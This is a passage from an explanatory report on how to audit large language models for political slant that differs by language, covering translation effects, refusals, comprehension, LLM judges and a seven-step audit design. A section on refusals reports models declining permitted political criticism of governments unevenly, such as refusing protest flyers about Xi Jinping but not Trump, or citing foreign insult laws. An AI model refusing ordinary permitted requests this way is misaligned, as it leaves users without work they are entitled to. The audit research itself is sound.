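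The audits differ on which developer's models have the largest gaps. Ahmed and colleagues found the least censorship bias in Anthropic's models, whereas the company's Claude 3 Opus had the largest gap in Waight's original test. The two audits tested different model versions and made different comparisons. For example, a model equally favourable to Beijing in both Chinese scripts but critical in English would have no gap in Ahmed's test and a large one in Waight's.

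There is some evidence that larger models have larger gaps between languages. Claude 3 Opus had a larger gap than Claude 3 Sonnet, and Ahmed and colleagues advise users to choose smaller models. In Ko's test, GPT-4o-mini passed every question in both languages, while GPT-4o failed two in Chinese. But in Alali's audit, translating the question changed o3-mini's position on six issues and GPT-5's on only three.

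Ko and Messing also disagree about whether newer models are improving. Ko points to GPT-5.2, which passed every question in both languages, and to Gemini 3 Pro, which did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Messing finds that the gap on China has persisted and tends to be larger. Both can be right because a model can state in either language that Taiwan governs itself and still describe Beijing's leaders more warmly in Chinese.

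## What a gap between languages shows, and how to design an audit

If a model's answers favour Ukraine more in Ukrainian than in Russian, its training texts in the two languages may differ politically. But the translated questions may also differ in meaning, or the model may infer who is asking. Its post-training, its refusals and its grasp of the two languages could also contribute to the gap. An auditor has to test these explanations before attributing the gap to the corpus.

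### Translation that shifts the meaning

Translators can change a question's slant without making an error. Russian has two common words for what happened to Crimea in 2014: *anneksiya*, which suggests an illegal seizure, and *prisoyedineniye*, which means joining. A model may well answer differently depending on which one the translator chose.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of wording alone. They had 11 models write news articles, editorials and reports on 14 topics, such as immigration, in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten written without a requested side. They trained a simple classifier to tell the first two sets apart, then used it to place the third set on a scale between them.

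On average, changing the language moved the neutral passages by 0.284 points on this scale, and changing the model moved them by 0.085. Replacing a word such as "about" with a near-synonym such as "concerning" moved them by 0.163, more than half the effect of changing the language. A second translation would change several phrases at once, so it might move them further. The models also had similar patterns, and the average of any ten predicted the eleventh's fairly well (mean correlation 0.61). This similarity doesn't rule out translation as the cause, because all 11 models received the same translated prompts.

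The best way to test whether translation explains a gap is to commission several independent translations of every question. If three Russian versions score −46, −45 and −43 and three Ukrainian ones score −72, −70 and −69, translation is an unlikely explanation. If the Russian versions range from −70 to −45, translation could explain the whole gap. Ahmed and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using two scripts for the same Chinese wording, but few languages allow this.

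### Guessing who is asking

A model might infer from a question in Ukrainian that the user is Ukrainian, and give the answer a Ukrainian would probably like. It could have learned what Ukrainians think from English newspapers. The gap between languages would then reveal little about the Ukrainian part of the corpus.

Chupilkin's prompts did not state the user's nationality, so language was the only clue to it, and his results fit either explanation. An auditor can separate the two explanations by stating the user's nationality in the prompt and testing every nationality in every language. The scores below are invented, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

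| Stated user and prompt language | If nationality causes the gap | If language causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, writing in Ukrainian | −70 | −70 |
| Ukrainian, writing in Russian | −70 | −45 |
| Russian, writing in Ukrainian | −45 | −70 |
| Russian, writing in Russian | −45 | −45 |

Real results would probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

### Post-training that differs by language

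Developers may post-train a model on many political examples in English and almost none in Ukrainian. To detect the effect of this imbalance, an auditor can compare the base model, which has had only pretraining, with the finished assistant. A gap in the base model can't come from post-training. Base models continue text rather than answer questions, so the auditor would compare the probabilities the model assigns to two endings of the same sentence, such as "legitimate" and "illegitimate" in a sentence about the 2014 referendum.

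Weeber and colleagues could not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training in their European comparison, because all 15 of their models had already been trained to follow instructions. Their preference training in English shifted answers in all five languages, so post-training can matter even in languages it doesn't include. They cite a study by Choenni and colleagues, who trained a model further on Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian text and found that training on several languages together best preserved cultural differences between languages. A developer who adds languages to post-training might therefore widen or narrow a gap without changing the pretraining corpus.

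### Refusals

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, asked ten commercial models to produce political criticism of governments in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about five freer ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, although the board ran its tests from Australia.

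These refusals depended on the country in the request. An audit with questions about Thailand's king only in Thai and about Britain's only in English would show a gap between the languages even if language had no effect. Asking about every leader in every language avoids this problem. If refusals then vary by leader in the same way in every language, that suggests a general rule, probably from post-training, rather than an effect of the pretraining text in one language.

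The auditor should also report the lowest possible win rate, which counts every refusal as a loss, and the highest, which counts every refusal as a win. Amayuelas and colleagues found 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, and language still mattered more than the choice of model after they removed the affected results.

### Low comprehension that looks like sympathy

A model that understands a language poorly can seem to favour the other side. Chupilkin scores each model by subtracting its agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements from its agreement with pro-Russian ones. Scores can range from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

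Suppose a model's true score is −55 in every language, but it understands only half the statements in a rare one and rates the rest at random. Random ratings average about the same for both sides, so they contribute a score of zero. If k is the share of statements that the model understands,

observed score = k × true score + (1 − k) × 0,

which here is 0.5 × (−55), or about −27. An auditor who ignored comprehension would conclude that text in the rare language is much more sympathetic to Russia.

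Chupilkin's actual scores for Swedish (−53.87) and Sango (−27.31) fit this explanation almost exactly, but they would also fit a real political difference between the texts. His method protects against a model that agrees with whatever it doesn't understand, because the extra agreement cancels out in the subtraction. It doesn't protect against random answers or a model that always picks the middle of the scale when unsure.

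Poor comprehension pulls every score towards zero, while sympathy for Russia moves scores in one direction. The auditor can therefore add another dispute on which the model scores about +55 in well-supported languages. If it scores about +27 in Sango, poor comprehension is the more likely explanation for both results.

Factual questions with two possible answers can measure comprehension directly. A model that understands half of them and guesses the rest will get about 75% right. Dividing the observed score by k, the share of questions the model understands, gives an estimate of the true score, but a precise estimate needs many questions. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error puts k between about 0.33 and 0.67, so the true score could be between −83 and −41. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to between −62 and −50. The questions should be about as hard as the political statements,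 or k will be wrong.

Competence can differ even between two scripts of one language. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 in English to answer in Chinese, it failed 975 times when the request was for Traditional characters and 22 times when it was for Simplified ones. Many of the failed answers were in Chinese written in Latin letters.

The effects of poor comprehension are hardest to separate from those of corpus composition in the languages where state media matter most. State media make up a large share of Uyghur and Turkmen text partly because there is little other text in those languages, and a model trained on little text will also understand the language less well.

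### Forced choice or open answers

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements with fixed answer options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies forced models to choose one of the options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced, and their answers also changed depending on how they were forced to choose and how the statements were paraphrased. The answers differed again when models wrote open-ended text, which is closer to what users ask for.

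*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, but accepts that it misses the richness of open answers. The defence is fair if the auditor only wants to know whether a model's choices differ between two languages. It doesn't justify concluding that users of those languages receive different essays or news summaries.

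*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is an alternative built from real conversations. It turns users' requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, keeping spelling mistakes such as "poeem", and combines them with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings to produce 2,490,576 prompts. When the wording was neutral, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half its responses on 180 of the 212 issues, although that stance was often neutral.

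IssueBench is only in English, and a translation would still reflect the issues English speakers raise and how they ask about them. An auditor of Chinese answers should instead collect requests from Chinese users, who in the WildChat conversations often wanted school essays and work documents. The same stance could matter more in an essay that a pupil hands in than in the answer to a multiple-choice question that no user asked.

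Both formats require many wordings. In the *Clash of Languages* experiment, 88% of the variation between neutral passages occurred among passages with the same model, language and topic. Removing the randomness from the models' output didn't change this, so repeating a question can't replace varying its wording. The pattern of results by language and topic was reliable when Amayuelas and colleagues averaged all 11 models (a reliability of 0.93), but the result for one model on one topic in one language was not (0.40).

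### Judges with their own lean

Auditors usually use an LLM judge to rate open answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several known faults of such judges. They tend to favor the first answer shown, longer answers, and answers from models in their own family, and they are less reliable in languages with little training text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu in which five judges evaluated answers in 25 languages. Their agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

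*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that used a language model as a judge but never compared it with human raters, or didn't report results separately for each language. In one study, only 8.4% of the answers that a judge ranked first kept that rank in all five repetitions, which presented the answers in random order.

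A judge that rates Chinese prose as warmer than English prose would create a gap even if the answers had the same content. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests for this with pairs of answers where people have already established which is better, changing only the language the judge sees them in. A judge without a language bias would choose the same answer each time. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studies language bias in seven judges using exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages.

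Political slant has no agreed correct ratings, so a judge that passes these tests may still favor one side. The auditor also needs native speakers to rate a sample of the political answers in each language. The raters should come from more than one political camp, because a panel of exiles and a panel of government supporters could each agree among themselves but disagree with each other.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), two Claude models agreed 94% of the time on whether a pair of answers treated both sides equally, and Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. But the models could all have overlooked the same faults. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed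 when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

The choice of judge can also change the overall level of slant measured. In an additional test by Amayuelas and colleagues, three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs as even-handed, so the share of uneven pairs varied fivefold, from 2.8% to 14.1%. But the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so these comparisons are safer to report than a single percentage.

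### Where to put zero

A model's slant depends on the reference point. Suppose half of a model's answers in some language support a border treaty.

| Reference point | Support at that point | Slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's English answers | 60% | 10 points against |
| A poll of the country's adults | 40% | 10 points in favour |
| A survey of experts | 75% | 25 points against |
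| Equal treatment of both sides | 50% | None |

English answers are the easiest reference to obtain, but using them assumes they are neutral. Polls are the natural choice for disputes about values, except where people hide their opinions. IssueBench compared models with US voters on 20 issues and found that every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Expert consensus suits questions of fact, if experts are free to disagree.

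Equal treatment appeals to developers because it doesn't require an estimate of what people think. But someone still has to choose the two sides. By this standard, a model that wrote equally persuasive essays defending a historian's account of the Holocaust and a denier's would count as even-handed.

The scale that Amayuelas and colleagues used avoids all four reference points by measuring a model's neutral text against its own arguments for and against. But if a model has seen only mild criticism of a government in a language because that government censors critics, it may write a mild case against the government. A neutral passage halfway between the two cases would then still favour the government, and the scale would record no slant. The scale is therefore suitable for measuring consistency but not for detecting missing views.

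### Why a zero gap does not prove balance

A model's score in a language can be split into a lean c that all its languages share and a lean d that is specific to that language. For languages A and B,

gap = (c + d_A) − (c + d_B) = d_A − d_B.

Subtracting one language's score from another's cancels any lean they share, however large. If a model scores −50 in both Russian and Ukrainian, the gap is zero, but the model still strongly favours Ukraine in both. The models Chupilkin tested leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, and the gaps between languages can't show whether that shared lean is justified.

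The corpora could also differ greatly without producing a gap between the answers. If the views in a model's answers come mostly from English text, it may give similar answers in Russian and Ukrainian even though its training texts in those languages disagree. An audit of the corpus therefore has to examine the texts as well as the model's answers.

### A full audit in seven steps

Suppose two neighbouring countries, with languages A and B, disagree about a border treaty.

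1. *Choose the target population and the reference point.* The auditor might choose the adults of each country and use polls as the reference. Publishing this choice in advance prevents the auditor from picking whichever reference gives the most striking result.

2. *Sample pages about the treaty in each language.* Native speakers should choose the search terms, preferring place names and dates to loaded words. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample in one pass through a corpus of unknown size. To get 1,000 pages, a program keeps the first 1,000, then accepts the i-th page with probability 1,000/i and discards a random earlier one to make room.

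3. *Label each page's source and stance.* At least two native speakers should label the stance without seeing the source, so that they don't mark a page as favourable just because a state agency published it. Disagreement is normal. When two people labelled 200 English documents for Ceron's team, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.655 and ranged from 0.887 on environmental protection to 0.483 on financial policy.

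4. *Estimate the shares, with their errors.* If 580 of 1,000 pages in language A support the treaty, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But pages from one website tend to agree with each other. If the sample has 20 pages from each of 50 sites and the correlation within sites is 0.5, the 1,000 pages are worth only about 95 independent ones, and the margin grows to 10 points. Neither margin covers text that the crawler missed.

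5. *Predict the gap before questioning the model.* If support for the treaty is 58% in language A and 40% in language B, answers in A should be more favourable. One correct prediction proves little, so the auditor should predict the direction for ten unrelated disputes. Guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Some disputes with no difference between the corpora should serve as controls.

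6. *Measure the gap.* The auditor should turn web search off, use several translations and many wordings, and include the tests for nationality, refusals and comprehension. If possible, the base model should be tested as well as the finished assistant.

7. *Change the mix and retrain a small open model.* One version would learn from the original text, and another from text in which support for the treaty in language A is 40% instead of 58%. The amount of text, the topics and the post-training should stay the same. Each version needs several training runs, because runs on the same text differ by chance. If the gap shrinks by much more than the runs differ, the balance of views in the text caused at least part of it.

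If the answers in step 7 don't change, the auditor can repeat the step with the English text, in case the model draws its opinions from that text. Continuing to train an existing model would take less compute than training a new one from scratch, but the altered text would come last and might have too much influence. A small model may behave differently from a large one, so the auditor should test at least two sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks.

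To cover millions of pages, the auditor would need a program to extend the native speakers' labels, and the program's errors can distort the measured share of each viewpoint. The program that Ceron's team used for political leaning correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of American news but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but based on the published error rates, the program's labels would give a ratio of about 1.4. An auditor can correct for known error rates but must measure them separately in each language.

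They must also come from the right kind of text. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier on encyclopedia articles to detect censored Chinese. It was 99.98% accurate on encyclopedia articles but 91% accurate on news.

### What auditors can obtain

Apertus is the most suitable large model for such an audit because its training text covers so many languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released base and post-trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the scripts for preparing the training data, and copies of the model saved during training. An auditor could use these copies to see when a gap appears and what text the model had trained on by then.

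The base version is especially useful because Apertus's post-training includes a procedure for controversial topics. However, the test used for Chinese state media, in which a model completes distinctive phrases, would work poorly on Apertus because its developers trained it with a method that keeps it from reciting its training text. An auditor would have to search the training data instead.

For commercial models, the training-content summaries that EU law requires are a partial substitute. An auditor could check the listed domain names against Li and colleagues' 1,183 state-media addresses and a list of exile newspapers. If a summary lists a state agency but no exile newspaper in the same language, the auditor could ask the provider why. But the domain list covers only what the provider scraped itself, so it might omit a newspaper whose text came from a public corpus. A summary could suggest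 where to look in step 2, but it can't replace the sample.

Developers also publish political evaluations of their own models, mostly based on American politics. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing sides. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The company focused on current US debates and did not assess international ones. It released the requests and grading instructions, so auditors could reuse the method for disputes in other countries.

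OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting political opinions as the tested model's own. OpenAI began with American English and reported early signs that the main types of bias are consistent across regions. The amount of bias and the side it favours could still differ by language, and OpenAI published no results by language.

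The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could show bias under the same estimate. An auditor could learn much more if developers reported this rate for political questions alone, separately for each language.
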